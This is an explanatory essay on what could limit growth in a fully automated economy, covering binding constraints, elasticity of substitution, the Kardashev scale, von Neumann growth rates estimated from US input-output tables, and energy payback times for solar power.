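# What limits the growth of advanced technological civilisations: energy, materials, computation, information and coordination

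## What it means for a constraint to bind growth

A technological civilisation grows when it produces more energy, materials, machines and computation than before. Economists have long asked what limits this growth, usually over a few decades. Astronomers who search for signals from other civilisations have asked the same question about periods of thousands of years and societies that use the whole output of a star. Artificial intelligence has recently brought the two lines of work together. For most of history, the supply of human workers limited production. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do most human work, would remove that limit, and another would take its place. Many writers expect the next limit to be energy. Others point to minerals, computer chips, construction times, scientific knowledge, or the difficulty of coordinating people and institutions.

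### Bottlenecks and substitutes

Take a workshop that makes large pumps. Each pump needs 2 tonnes of steel and 10 megawatt-hours of electricity, and neither input can stand in for the other. In a month the workshop receives 100 tonnes of steel and 1,000 megawatt-hours. Its output is the smaller of two numbers:

$$\text{pumps} = \min\left(\frac{\text{steel}}{2}, \frac{\text{electricity}}{10}\right) = \min(50, 100) = 50$$

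Doubling the workshop's electricity supply would not increase its output, while two more tonnes of steel would let it make one more pump. Steel is the binding constraint until the workshop gets 200 tonnes a month, after which electricity binds instead. Whether an input binds depends on its supply relative to everything else in the recipe, not on how much of it the workshop uses or how much it costs.

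For a whole economy, the binding constraint is the input or limit whose relaxation would raise growth, while relaxing the others would change little. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005), in *Growth Diagnostics*, built a method for development policy on this idea, aimed at governments with long lists of recommended reforms and little political capital to spend on them. In their model every distortion in the economy has a multiplier, which measures how much welfare would improve if the government eased that distortion slightly. The multiplier is zero when the constraint does not bind. They advise going after the largest multipliers, and these need not belong to the largest distortions. A country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing from dropping the tax, if it is short of worthwhile investments and not of savings. (Distortions also interact, so easing one can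 aggravate another, in bad cases enough to leave the country worse off.)

Real recipes are less rigid than the workshop's. With cheap enough electricity it might machine its castings thinner and save steel. The elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another: it is the percentage by which producers shift the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. At σ = 0 the recipe is fixed. A standard formula covers the other cases. Set output and both inputs to 1 at the start, and give electricity (E) and steel (S) equal weight:

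$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}E^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}S^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \quad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

(At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of E times S.) Now hold steel fixed and let electricity grow.

| Elasticity σ | Output with 10 times the electricity | Output with unlimited electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no ceiling |
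| 2 | 4.33 | no ceiling |

A fixed supply of one input puts a ceiling on output, no matter how much the other grows, only if the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1. Economists call such inputs complements.

Much of the argument about AI and growth depends on this number. Jones and Tonetti apply the same kind of formula to the tasks that make up an economy, and use the term "weak links" for an elasticity well below one. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example of matrix inversion, which computers do very quickly, though a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. According to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Jones sets σ at 0.2, the value in the second row of the table.

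The value of σ can also change. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* points out that a supply chain has many stages, each with its own elasticity. As one input becomes very plentiful, the stages where it substitutes poorly for other inputs matter more, and the economy as a whole behaves as if σ had fallen. An elasticity measured near today's input proportions may therefore be a poor guide to an economy with a thousand times more of one input.

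### Growth rates, stocks and flows

An economy that grows at a steady rate r follows an exponential curve, and its doubling time T depends on r alone:

$$X(t) = X(0)\,e^{rt}, \quad T = \frac{\ln 2}{r} \approx \frac{0.69}{r}$$

Output doubles in 69 years at 1% growth a year and in 35 years at 2%, and ten doublings multiply it by about a thousand. A rate of 0.69 per year means doubling every year. Higher rates are easy to misread. Growth at 1.15 per year makes output 3.2 times as large after twelve months, which is more than a 115% rise, because the growth compounds within the year.

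Growth of this kind runs into two sorts of resource. A stock is a fixed amount, such as the ore in a deposit or the oil in the ground, and use depletes it. A flow arrives at its own pace whether or not anyone uses it, as sunlight does. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, compare the stock to a fuel tank and work out how long it lasts when demand grows exponentially. If the stock would last L years at today's rate of use, then under growth it lasts

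$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + rL)}{r}$$

A supply that would last a thousand years at the current rate of use runs out in about 152 years if use grows by 2% a year. Finding a second deposit of the same size adds only 34 years. If use doubles every year, the original supply lasts a little over nine years and the second deposit adds one more.

A flow never runs out, but use cannot exceed it. The time to reach that ceiling is the logarithm of the ratio between the flow and today's use, divided by the growth rate r. An economy that reaches the ceiling can keep using the source at that rate for as long as the flow continues.

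### Speed limits and size limits

A speed limit constrains how fast an economy can grow, and is naturally expressed as a growth rate or a doubling time. The two years it takes to build a factory are one example. A size limit, such as the amount of sunlight that falls on the Earth, constrains how large the economy can become, however slowly it grows.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) treats the speed of growth and the height of its eventual plateau as separate questions. It suggests that output in a highly automated economy could double every few years, or even months, at its peak growth rate. It puts human energy use at roughly 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, which leaves room for growth by a factor of 10,000, or about 13 doublings. That would take some 460 years at 2% annual growth, or 13 years if energy use doubled every year. Forethought's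 *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* gives a lower estimate for the potential of Earth-based solar power, about 3,000 times the energy the economy now captures. This threefold difference changes the date of reaching the limit by less than two doublings. Errors about the growth rate matter much more, since halving the rate doubles the time to reach the limit.

The same resource can limit both how large a civilisation grows and how fast it gets there. Sunlight caps how much solar energy a planet can use, and the energy payback time (how long an energy system must run to produce the energy that went into building it) caps how fast the supply can expand. Someone who says that energy is the limit may mean either, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The distinction blurs a little near a size limit, because a finite stock begins to slow growth well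 before it runs out. Miners take the best ore first, so each further tonne needs more machinery and fuel.

### The Kardashev scale

Ranking civilisations by energy goes back to a 1964 paper by the Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who wanted to know how powerful a transmission from another civilisation would have to be for radio telescopes on Earth to detect it. *What Kardashev Really Said* (Nielsen, 2014) quotes the original definitions. A Type I civilisation has technology "close to the level presently attained on the earth" and uses about 4 × 10¹² watts. A Type II civilisation can harness everything its star radiates, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, for example with a Dyson sphere. Later writers usually picture a Dyson swarm, made up of many separate collectors in orbit. A Type III civilisation controls energy on the scale of a galaxy, about 4 × 10³⁷ watts.

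Kardashev's Type I roughly described humanity as it was in 1964. The more familiar definition, mastery of a whole planet's energy, came later. The astronomer Carl Sagan raised the threshold to 10¹⁶ watts and rated humanity at about 0.7, and the physicist Michio Kaku defined Type I as using all the sunlight that strikes the planet. Nielsen complains that readers seldom know which version a writer means.

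Kardashev assumed that energy use would grow by 1% a year and concluded that a civilisation would reach Type II in about 3,200 years. Type II uses 10¹⁴ times as much power as Type I, and the natural logarithm of 10¹⁴, 32.2, divided by 0.01 is 3,220. Nachtrieb and Smith report that energy use actually grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. At that rate, the transition from Type I to Type II would take about 1,500 years. An early projection by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner used 7%, in line with the data of the time, which would give 460 years. All three calculations have the same ceiling and differ only in the assumed growth rate, which the scale does not specify.

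For this reason Haqq-Misra and colleagues, in *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2025), propose treating the scale as a "luminosity limit", the most starlight a civilisation could harvest within a certain region of space. The limit does not predict how much a civilisation will harvest. They note that growth in energy use has slowed since von Hoerner wrote and may fall to zero, and that later writers tend to combine two separate assumptions, that a civilisation will use more energy and that it will spread over more space. Only one of their ten scenarios for Earth a thousand years from now passes the modern Type I threshold.

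They also explain that energy has lasted as a yardstick because every living thing and every complex system needs energy that can do work, so the measure applies even to civilisations about which nothing else is known. This is a fair defence of energy as a measure, but it does not make energy the binding constraint. The pump workshop needed electricity too, but it lacked steel.

### Why AI reopens the question

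Human labour has long been the input that limits growth, because factories can make more machines but not the people to run them. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) attributes today's modest investment to this shortage. Americans consume about four-fifths of what their economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff extra factories.

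If AI can do cognitive work and also control robots, the economy can build its own workers. Factories could then produce the robots, chips and power plants needed for more factories, and physical output might grow very fast. This is called an industrial explosion. Its maximum speed is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder estimates that output could double roughly every year with present American production methods.

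Production without human labour still requires a combination of inputs. Bucci, Prettner and Saadaoui (2025), in *Robotic versus traditional capital complementarity and economic growth*, model an economy with no human workers, only robots, AI and conventional machinery. The problem becomes how to divide investment between robots and AI, and conventional machinery. In one version of the model in Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 4*, an automated economy grows at most 1.15 per year, doubling in about seven months, and energy production is the tightest bottleneck. Making all energy free raises the maximum to about 1.5 per year, a doubling time of five and a half months. The industries that make capital goods, such as machine tools and steel, then become the binding constraint.

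*Weak links and limits to economic growth* includes the reply that a low elasticity of substitution stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This seems partly right. If the economy can manufacture the scarce input, scarcity slows growth but doesn't end it, because producers can invest in making more of that input. Transformative AI would make labour an input that can be manufactured, but it would not do the same for ore or sunlight.

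Candidates for the next binding constraint include the following:

- Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect that at the limits of technology robots could consist of abundant elements such as carbon, so that energy would cap their number.
- All the energy a civilisation uses on a planet ends up as waste heat, and the planet may become too hot before energy runs short.
- Particular elements, such as copper or tin, may run out or become very expensive to extract.
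- Advanced chips and other complex machines have long supply chains, and one commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* expects the doubling of chip production to be the main bottleneck.
- Factories take months or years to build, and a half-built factory produces nothing.
- An economy of AI workers runs on computation, and physics may restrict how much computation each unit of energy can buy.
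- For elaborate goods such as medical equipment, according to *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit*, the barrier may lie more in research, design and coordination than in physical throughput.
- Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that people still perform to hold back output even after machines have taken over most of the others.
- Output may grow only as fast as people want more things, as another commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1* suggests.
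- Governments may decide not to allow explosive growth.

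## How fast a fully automated economy could copy itself

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest an automated economy can grow. It depends on how much equipment is needed to make each product and how quickly the economy can make more of that equipment. Binder estimates this rate from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and American military planners later used it to study how fast industry could remobilise for war. Leontief's 1945 projection of how much steel the United States would need in 1950 was accurate to within a couple of percentage points.

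### The balance equation

The first part of Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from bookkeeping. Whatever an industry makes in a year goes into other products, replaces worn-out equipment, adds to the stock of equipment, or leaves the production system for households and foreign buyers. Three tables describe the needs of production:

- A, the intermediate inputs: how many dollars of good i it takes to make a dollar of product j, such as the steel that goes into a car.
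- B, the capital: how many dollars' worth of good i must stand in place, as machinery or buildings, for each dollar of j that an industry makes per year.
- D, the depreciation: how many dollars of good i the industry needs each year to replace capital that has worn out, again per dollar of j.

Write x for the list of all industries' outputs and c for household consumption, and leave out foreign trade. Then

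$$x = Ax + Dx + B\frac{dx}{dt} + c$$

For the fastest possible growth, Binder sets consumption to zero and looks for a path on which every industry expands at the same rate g. On such a path the industries keep fixed proportions v, and the equation becomes

$$g\,Bv = (I - A - D)\,v$$

The right-hand side is what remains of each product after production has used up its inputs and replaced its worn-out machines. The left-hand side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires. For most values of g, no set of proportions makes the two sides equal. A result in matrix algebra, the Perron-Frobenius theorem, picks out one solution in which every industry has a positive output, and its g is the von Neumann growth rate. (In practice one computes the largest eigenvalue of the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹B and divides 1 by it.)

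An economy with other proportions can expand some of its industries faster than g for a while, but not indefinitely. Over a long enough period, even a planner who ultimately wants only shoes will get the most by moving the economy towards the proportions v, letting it grow, and switching to shoes near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, because a driver on a long trip can save time by taking the motorway even if it isn't on the direct route.

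### A two-sector example

Consider an economy with only two industries, power and machinery. Each column below gives what one industry needs for a dollar of annual output.

| Need per dollar of annual output | Power | Machinery |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity used up | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Machine parts used up | 0 | 0.10 |
| Machinery in place as capital | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| Machinery replaced each year | 0.15 | 0.10 |

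Suppose the power industry makes $100 of electricity a year. It uses $10 itself, and the other $90 is enough for a machinery output of $300. Of that machinery, $30 goes into other machines as parts, $15 replaces worn-out equipment in power stations, and $30 replaces worn-out equipment in the machine factories. That leaves $225 for expansion. The capital already in place is worth $600, half of it in each industry, so

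$$g = \frac{225}{600} = 0.375 \text{ per year}$$

and the economy doubles in about 1.85 years.

If every plant ran twice as many hours, the same output would need only $300 of capital. If machines wear out with age rather than use, annual replacement also halves, to $22.50, and the growth rate rises to 247.5/300, or 0.825. If they wear out in proportion to use, replacement stays at $45 and the rate is 0.75. In both cases, running hours strongly affect the growth rate because they change how much output the economy gets from each dollar of capital.

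### The American numbers

For the real calculation, Binder uses the 2017 tables, the latest detailed set, which cover 398 industries. Capital stocks and depreciation come from the government's Fixed Assets accounts. These accounts cover only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each detailed industry the capital needs of its broader group, which makes the model's capital data less detailed than its list of industries. Binder also adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants to $27 trillion of private capital, since private industry could not run without them.

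Machines that replace workers also cost something to build, so the model has two extra sectors. One makes robot bodies, which cost $30,000 each. A robot works almost around the clock and does the work of about four people who earn $70,000 a year. The other sector runs data centres, which supply the intelligence for both robots and office work. Binder assumes that an eight-chip server, with its share of the building, cooling and power equipment, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The number of workers replaced depends on Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computation matches a human brain, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude.

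The results are annual growth rates. "Emergency" running means day-and-night shifts, as in wartime, with realistic stops for maintenance. The last column shows the rates with no stops.

| Adjustments, added one after another | Today's running hours | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
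| Delays in delivery and construction | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time after all four | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns. Running hours make more difference than any other adjustment, which fits the two-sector example. Robots can change tools and make repairs faster than human crews, but furnaces still have to cool and cutting edges still wear down.

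At the estimated prices, robots and computing barely slow growth. If both cost ten times as much, the second row's emergency rate drops from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time lengthens from under 11 months to 18. Binder calls this effect insignificant, which seems to understate a fall of two-fifths, though growth would still be extremely fast by historical standards. The test also covers only part of the uncertainty about computation. Binder accepts that growth could be much slower if AI workers need a thousand times more computation than assumed, but expects this drag to pass as the cost of running AI falls.

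The mining and fuel adjustment is fairly mild too. It doubles the capital that mines and wells need, to represent poorer ores and more expensive energy. Binder estimates that, at today's costs, an economy that gave up fossil fuels altogether would take closer to two years than one to double. All the rates in the table are calculated as if people consumed nothing. If the economy reinvests half its output, it doubles in about 20 months.

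On the fastest path, machinery grows from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from under 5% to almost 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robot manufacturing accounts for 1.4%, and data centres for 0.5%. Most of the capital that has to double is buildings, machine tools, mills and power plants, so the economy would not double in six weeks even if a robot earned back its price in that time.

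On the available data, the United States seems typical of rich countries. Binder repeats the free-labour calculation for 18 rich countries with a coarser set of 45 industries, and gets rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. Britain and Ireland come out higher because of flaws in their data. The American rate is 0.54 on this coarser set instead of 0.61, because merging industries averages the fast-growing ones with the slow ones.

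### Starting from today's economy

This growth could not start immediately, because today's economy makes plenty of consumer goods and services but few machine tools. Making more machine tools requires existing ones.

A simple model gives a sense of the delay. Investors divert a share s of the existing economy's output into a new automated sector, which starts from nothing and reinvests everything it makes. If each dollar of its annual output needs k dollars of capital, its output matches that of the old economy after

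$$T = \frac{1}{g}\ln\left(1 + \frac{gk}{s}\right)$$

Binder gets about five years when s is 13%, roughly the share of American GDP that now goes into physical capital, and about twelve years when s is 0.1%. Cutting investment 130-fold adds only seven years because s appears inside a logarithm.

In the fuller version, an imaginary planner decides at each moment how much of the capacity of each of 71 industries to use and what new capacity to build. Households keep consuming as much as they do today. Machinery and basic metals double within months, because the country now makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the essential industries to grow, because they are already a large part of the economy, which leaves less slack to redirect, and because expanding them takes a lot of capital.

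If every plant moves to emergency running, utility output doubles after 2.4 years, quadruples after 3.8 and reaches eight times its present level after 4.9. With realistic construction times, the first doubling takes about four years, and Binder expects the second roughly two years later. The number of robots grows from almost none to about 20 million in year four and hundreds of millions by year eight. The one-year doubling time therefore applies to an economy that has already spent several years rebuilding.

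Stripping the existing capital, some $50 trillion of it, would speed up the copying by a few months at most. Much of that capital consists of homes, shops and hospitals that people are using, and even an empty house contains little that is useful for a steel mill.

The model's planner has perfect foresight and working robots from the start. Real investors would hesitate and the first automated building crews would be learning on the job, which would make growth slower than forecast. But companies will probably have moved a lot of capital into automation before AI can do all human work, which would speed it up. Binder mentions both effects but doesn't model either, so "about four years" could easily be off by a few years in either direction.

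### Production methods for cheap labour

American firms chose their 2017 methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. They bought durable, labour-saving equipment and built everything around people. In an automated economy labour is very cheap, and capital is precious because it can reproduce itself so quickly. Binder makes four changes to the recipes, all with existing technology:

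1. Remove what exists only for human workers, such as offices, payroll departments, staff lunches and driver's cabs. Together with shorter construction times, this gives a rate of 0.88 per year under emergency running.
2. Manage every plant more like the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder counts a third of the spread as a gap that AI could close.
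3. Build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, it grows a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of the machine's service comes when it is a negligible part of the capital stock.
4. Use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computing do a worker's job for roughly 8% of the wage.

All four changes together give 1.28 per year, or 1.41 with the most aggressive assumptions about short-lived equipment. The first change is the best supported, because an unstaffed factory clearly doesn't need a canteen. The aggressive equipment assumptions are much weaker, because they rest on engineering ceilings that the AI model Claude produced item by item, without measurements of how much cheaper the machines could become.

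As a separate check on cheap-labour methods, Binder calculates the free-labour growth rate for several years since 1947 and finds that it has more than halved. Technical progress in manufacturing mostly replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed per tonne of product. If labour costs almost nothing, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and modest equipment may be a better investment than a 2017 mill with five workers and far more machinery.

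Binder assumes that the automated economy uses the cheapest method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for each of 97 comparable products. A version limited to goods he can compare in physical units, such as tonnes of metal, reaches 1.12 per year once human workplaces are removed. Adding the less certain comparisons, better management and cheaper equipment raises this to between 1.69 and 1.84. However, he applies the 2017 figures for spare plant hours to every year, so part of the gain would disappear if mills in 1947 ran closer to capacity.

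His central range is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, a doubling time of four to eight months. The better-supported calculations give rates near the bottom of that range, so eight months seems easier to defend than four.

### Estimates that keep accelerating

Binder holds technology fixed, so his growth rate stays constant once the economy has the right proportions. Davidson and Hadshar ask what happens when production also improves the robots. They divide the industrial explosion into three stages.

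In the first stage, AI directs human workers, for example by tracking what each person does through phones or sensors and suggesting improvements. One guess is that individual workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that people who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce. Multiplied together and rounded, these gains give about ten times today's physical output. This increase can happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

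Robots take over physical work in the second stage, and growth can then compound. One estimate of the first doubling time compares the value that American manufacturing adds in a year with its capital, which is about twice as large. This suggests a doubling time of two years, which better management by AI might reduce to one. A second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and pays for itself in five months. The paper lengthens this to one or two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then shortens it again to account for cheap AI labour. Its summary puts the first doublings at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years".

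The manufacturing comparison is a one-sector version of Binder's model, and Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting it, so it is not independent support for his result.

Davidson and Hadshar differ from him about what comes next. In many industries, costs fall by a steady proportion each time total production doubles. From data on these experience curves, they expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before robots cost half as much to make, at which point the growth rate has doubled. If this takes three doublings, a middle value, and the number of robots initially doubles in one year, the first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. However many doublings follow, the total never exceeds six years.

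Something has to stop such a series. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that, before robots reached the number that sunlight on Earth could power, the doubling time would fall to days on conservative assumptions, hours on middling ones, and less than a second on aggressive ones. The last figure shows that the curves can't hold over such a range. For a more believable limit they turn to animals with brains: fruit fly populations can double in days and rats in about six weeks. Doublings this fast belong to the third stage, nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble products. (Forethought's later summary, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, calls it atomically precise manufacturing.)

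The biological comparison shows that matter can copy itself quickly, but it is weaker evidence about industry. A rat grows from food that other organisms have already made, while an automated economy has to smelt metal and build chip plants. Davidson and Hadshar also warn that the calculation covers only robots. If some other kind of equipment improves more slowly and nothing can replace it, growth will slow to the pace of that equipment, as with the fixed supply of steel in the pump workshop.

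### Smaller machines

The engineer Carl Feynman (2024), in *It's time for a self-reproducing machine*, proposes a quicker route that needs no nanotechnology. He starts with an ordinary machine shop that can make all its own parts, weighs 6,250 kilograms and fills 125 cubic metres. He then replaces the machinist with a robot and shrinks everything to a fifth of its length. The result, which he calls an Autofac, would weigh 50 kilograms and fit into one cubic metre.

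Many industrial processes run N times faster when the equipment is N times smaller, because tools and parts have less distance to travel. Feynman estimates that a full-size shop would take about a year to double. Running day and night would shorten this, and making everything five times smaller would shorten it much more, bringing the total to about five weeks. The small machines would multiply first and build full-sized goods later. He stops at a factor of five partly because some equipment, such as ovens and electric motors, does not follow this scaling rule.

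Earlier proposals for self-copying machines suggest a smaller gain. In the survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle find that copying time rises roughly with the fourth root of a machine's mass. A machine 125 times lighter would then copy itself 3.3 times as fast, rather than five times. NASA's plan from the early 1980s for a 100-tonne lunar factory allowed one year per copy, and a later design of about 20 kilograms allowed four and a half months. Freitas and Merkle conclude that machines a metre or more across would take months or years to copy themselves. Most of the machines surveyed exist only as designs, so the trend reflects engineers' expectations as much as how such machines would perform.

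Feynman's machine shop also depends on other industries to supply the steel it needs to copy itself. Binder's tables include the mine, the mill, the power station and the railway, and many of those depend on furnaces, reactors or large flows of material that gain little from shrinking. So even if the workshop could copy itself in five weeks, that would be weak evidence of how fast the whole economy could.

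### Fixed recipes, dollar values and extrapolation

Binder's model assumes that doubling the inputs exactly doubles output, with no new ideas and no savings from larger scale. By contrast, *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists three drivers that could make growth about ten times faster, and the first is that the economy would once again have increasing returns to scale, where doubling the inputs more than doubles output. Binder gets very fast growth without this, which makes his argument harder to dismiss. If larger scale and research also raise output, his growth rates are too low.

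Fixed recipes can also make the economy appear to copy itself faster than it could. The tables describe the average plant, on a site chosen because it was good, and the next plant may have worse land or be farther from a port. The tables also describe a country that imports many goods, but the model's closed economy makes everything at home, using American recipes even for products that Americans now import.

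Using dollars in place of tonnes and kilowatt-hours does not, in principle, change the growth rate, because a change in prices alters the units of the table but not the physical quantities it describes. If every machine in the two-sector example doubles in price, the machinery industry sells $600 a year. Parts take $60 and replacements $90, which leaves $450 for expansion. The capital in place is worth $1,200, so the growth rate is still 0.375.

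This holds only if each industry makes one product at one price, but real entries combine many products. The machinery row includes both conveyor belts and the equipment that prints circuits on chips, and the model in effect lets the economy turn one into the other at their 2017 prices. This hides shortages of particular machines. It is the most serious weakness in the dollar tables, because fast growth is likely to be limited by a shortage of particular machines rather than of machinery in general.

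It is harder to judge how far these numbers apply to a fully automated economy. Leontief's steel forecast covered five years in an economy whose structure stayed roughly the same. Binder applies the same kind of table to an economy in which machinery has 16 times its present share of output and people do no work. Erdil and Besiroglu caution that forecasts of explosive growth use models far outside the range in which anyone has seen them work. This warning applies less to a model built on recorded physical inputs than to one fitted to past GDP, because a steel mill will need ore and power whoever runs it. But it applies fully to the capital needed per unit of output, which nobody has measured in a factory designed for robots.

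Vasco Grilo raised a different objection when reposting Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, an interview with Binder. Grilo thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence about how likely it is. Grilo seems right about the growth rate itself, which is a maximum for given production methods. A forecast also needs to consider who would build the factories and whether anyone would stop them.

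### Physical output and GDP

Physical output can double each year without GDP doubling too. The economist Phil Trammell points out in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI* that real GDP is not a quantity of anything. Statisticians construct it by averaging the growth of different goods and services, with more weight on those that people spend more on.

If manufactured goods make up 20% of all spending and their output doubles in a year while services stay the same, measured GDP grows by about 15%. If goods later become so cheap that they make up only 2% of spending, another such doubling adds just 1.4% to GDP, even though the factories have expanded as fast as before.

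Binder avoids this problem by measuring how much the economy makes. On the fastest path, every industry grows at the same rate, so any index of output gives the same answer regardless of its weights. During the years of rebuilding, industries grow at very different speeds, so the economy has no single doubling date. For those years, Binder measures growth by electricity and other utilities, because every industry needs energy.

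## Energy as a limit on the speed of growth

Every industry uses energy, including those that build power stations and solar panels, so an economy can add to its energy supply only by using energy it already produces. A firm that runs short of copper can often switch to aluminium, but nothing can replace energy in general, because melting, cutting and moving matter all require it. Thermodynamics also sets a minimum energy requirement for many of these processes that no invention can lower. For these reasons, energy is a strong candidate for the first limit on an automated economy.

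The need to spend energy to get more of it leads directly to a speed limit. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day, so that its energy payback time T is ten days. If the economy puts its whole energy supply P into making more panels, then

$$P = T\,\frac{dP}{dt}, \quad \text{so} \quad g = \frac{1}{T}$$

With an energy payback time of ten days, the energy supply can grow at a rate of at most 0.1 per day, so it takes at least 6.9 days to double. Doubling takes less time than payback because new panels start supplying energy to build others before the old ones have returned the energy used to make them. The limit holds even if nothing else in the economy is scarce. An economy that also uses energy for purposes other than building panels grows more slowly.

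In a June 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that growth could be very fast because solar cells quickly generate the energy used to make them. He said the best cells already do this in under a year, and thin-film cells in equatorial deserts take about two-thirds of a year. Solar cells cost around $1,800 per watt in the 1950s and about $1 now. Shulman thought that another tenfold improvement or so was within physical limits, and that panels built cheaply for a short life would also help. He concluded that the energy supply could double in about a month.

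The arithmetic works, since a tenfold cut from two-thirds of a year gives an energy payback time of 24 days and a doubling time of at least 17 days, which leaves some room for the energy that goes into factories. But falling prices are weak evidence about the energy needed to make panels, because labour and equipment make up most of a panel's cost. This is why today's panels take several times longer to earn back their price than to generate the energy used to make them, and why the world's solar capacity takes years to double when its energy payback time would allow it to double in months.

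### Payback times across the economy

Other products, like energy, go into making more of themselves. Steel mills contain steel, for example, and machine tools are used to make machine tools. Binder therefore calculates a payback time for every industry, which is the time the industry needs to produce as much of its own product as its expansion uses, directly or indirectly. Each payback time gives an upper limit on how fast the whole economy can grow.

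The calculation uses the set-up from the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which assumes emergency running and no offices or canteens, but it leaves out construction delays. It covers two versions of the economy, one that burns today's fuels and one that runs on electricity from ordinary solar farms.

| Industry | Payback, today's fuels (years) | Growth limit (per year) | Payback, solar electricity (years) | Growth limit (per year) |
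|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 0.111 | 9.0 | 0.011 | 88.6 |
| Electric power | 0.082 | 12.3 | 1.57 | 0.64 |
| Machine tools | 0.079 | 12.6 | 0.079 | 12.6 |
| Iron and steel | 0.050 | 20.1 | 0.053 | 19.0 |
| Computing | 0.028 | 35.8 | 0.028 | 35.6 |
| Whole economy | | 1.15 | | 0.48 |

Energy is clearly the main constraint in the solar economy. The power industry alone would limit growth to 0.64 per year, and the economy as a whole reaches 0.48, three-quarters of that limit. In the fuel-burning economy, oil and gas have the longest payback time, but their limit of 9.0 is almost eight times the economy's maximum growth rate of 1.15. Energy ranks first there, only slightly ahead of machine tools, and no single industry explains why growth can't be faster.

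An economy can grow much more slowly than the limit set by any one of its industries. In the two-sector economy of power and machinery, both industries have a payback time of 1.33 years, which gives a limit of 0.75 per year, but the economy grows at only 0.375 per year. Power stations contain machinery, and making machinery takes electricity, so each industry has to expand to supply the other as well as itself. The gap can be much wider when hundreds of industries buy from one another.

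The table also understates energy's importance by splitting it between industries. A gas-fired power station takes little electricity to build, so its payback time is only a month, but the gas it burns is counted in a different row. A better test is to make all energy free at once, which raises the fuel-burning economy's limit from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, where machine tools and steel hold it back.

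That gain is modest. Running the factories nonstop helped more in Binder's earlier calculation, raising growth from 0.79 to 1.26. So as long as the economy burns fuel, energy is one constraint among several.

Free energy should make much more difference to the solar economy. Without its power industry, it has nearly the same mines, mills and machine shops as the fuel-burning economy, so it should also reach a rate of around 1.5, about three times its present 0.48. The solar case also matters more over a long period of growth. Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them would change the climate.

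Energy would therefore be the first limit on how fast a solar economy could grow if solar power always took a year and a half to generate as much energy as was used to build it. Whether it must take that long depends on how much material the system requires and how much energy it takes to produce that material.

### The least energy a material can take

A material's embodied energy is the energy used to produce it from raw resources, and its Gibbs floor is the least energy that thermodynamics allows. Steel currently takes about 13 megajoules per kilogram against a floor of 6.6, polyethylene 28 against 17.5, and aluminium 76 against 29. The current figures for metals exaggerate the gap because they count the energy in the fuel burnt to generate electricity, not just the electricity produced. The best iron and aluminium plants use about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely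 changed this ratio.

For some materials the floor is not a useful target. Copper made from sulphide ore has a floor below zero, because turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. Producing the copper still takes 37 megajoules per kilogram, largely because miners must dig up and crush some 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal. Titanium production uses far more energy than its floor, but every attempt to replace the existing process has failed. Plants that use less energy tend to need more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and that equipment is expensive in a fast-growing economy.

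Better chemistry might cut the energy needed to produce each kilogram of material by a factor of two or three. But to reduce the energy payback time from a year to days, engineers would have to use far less material.

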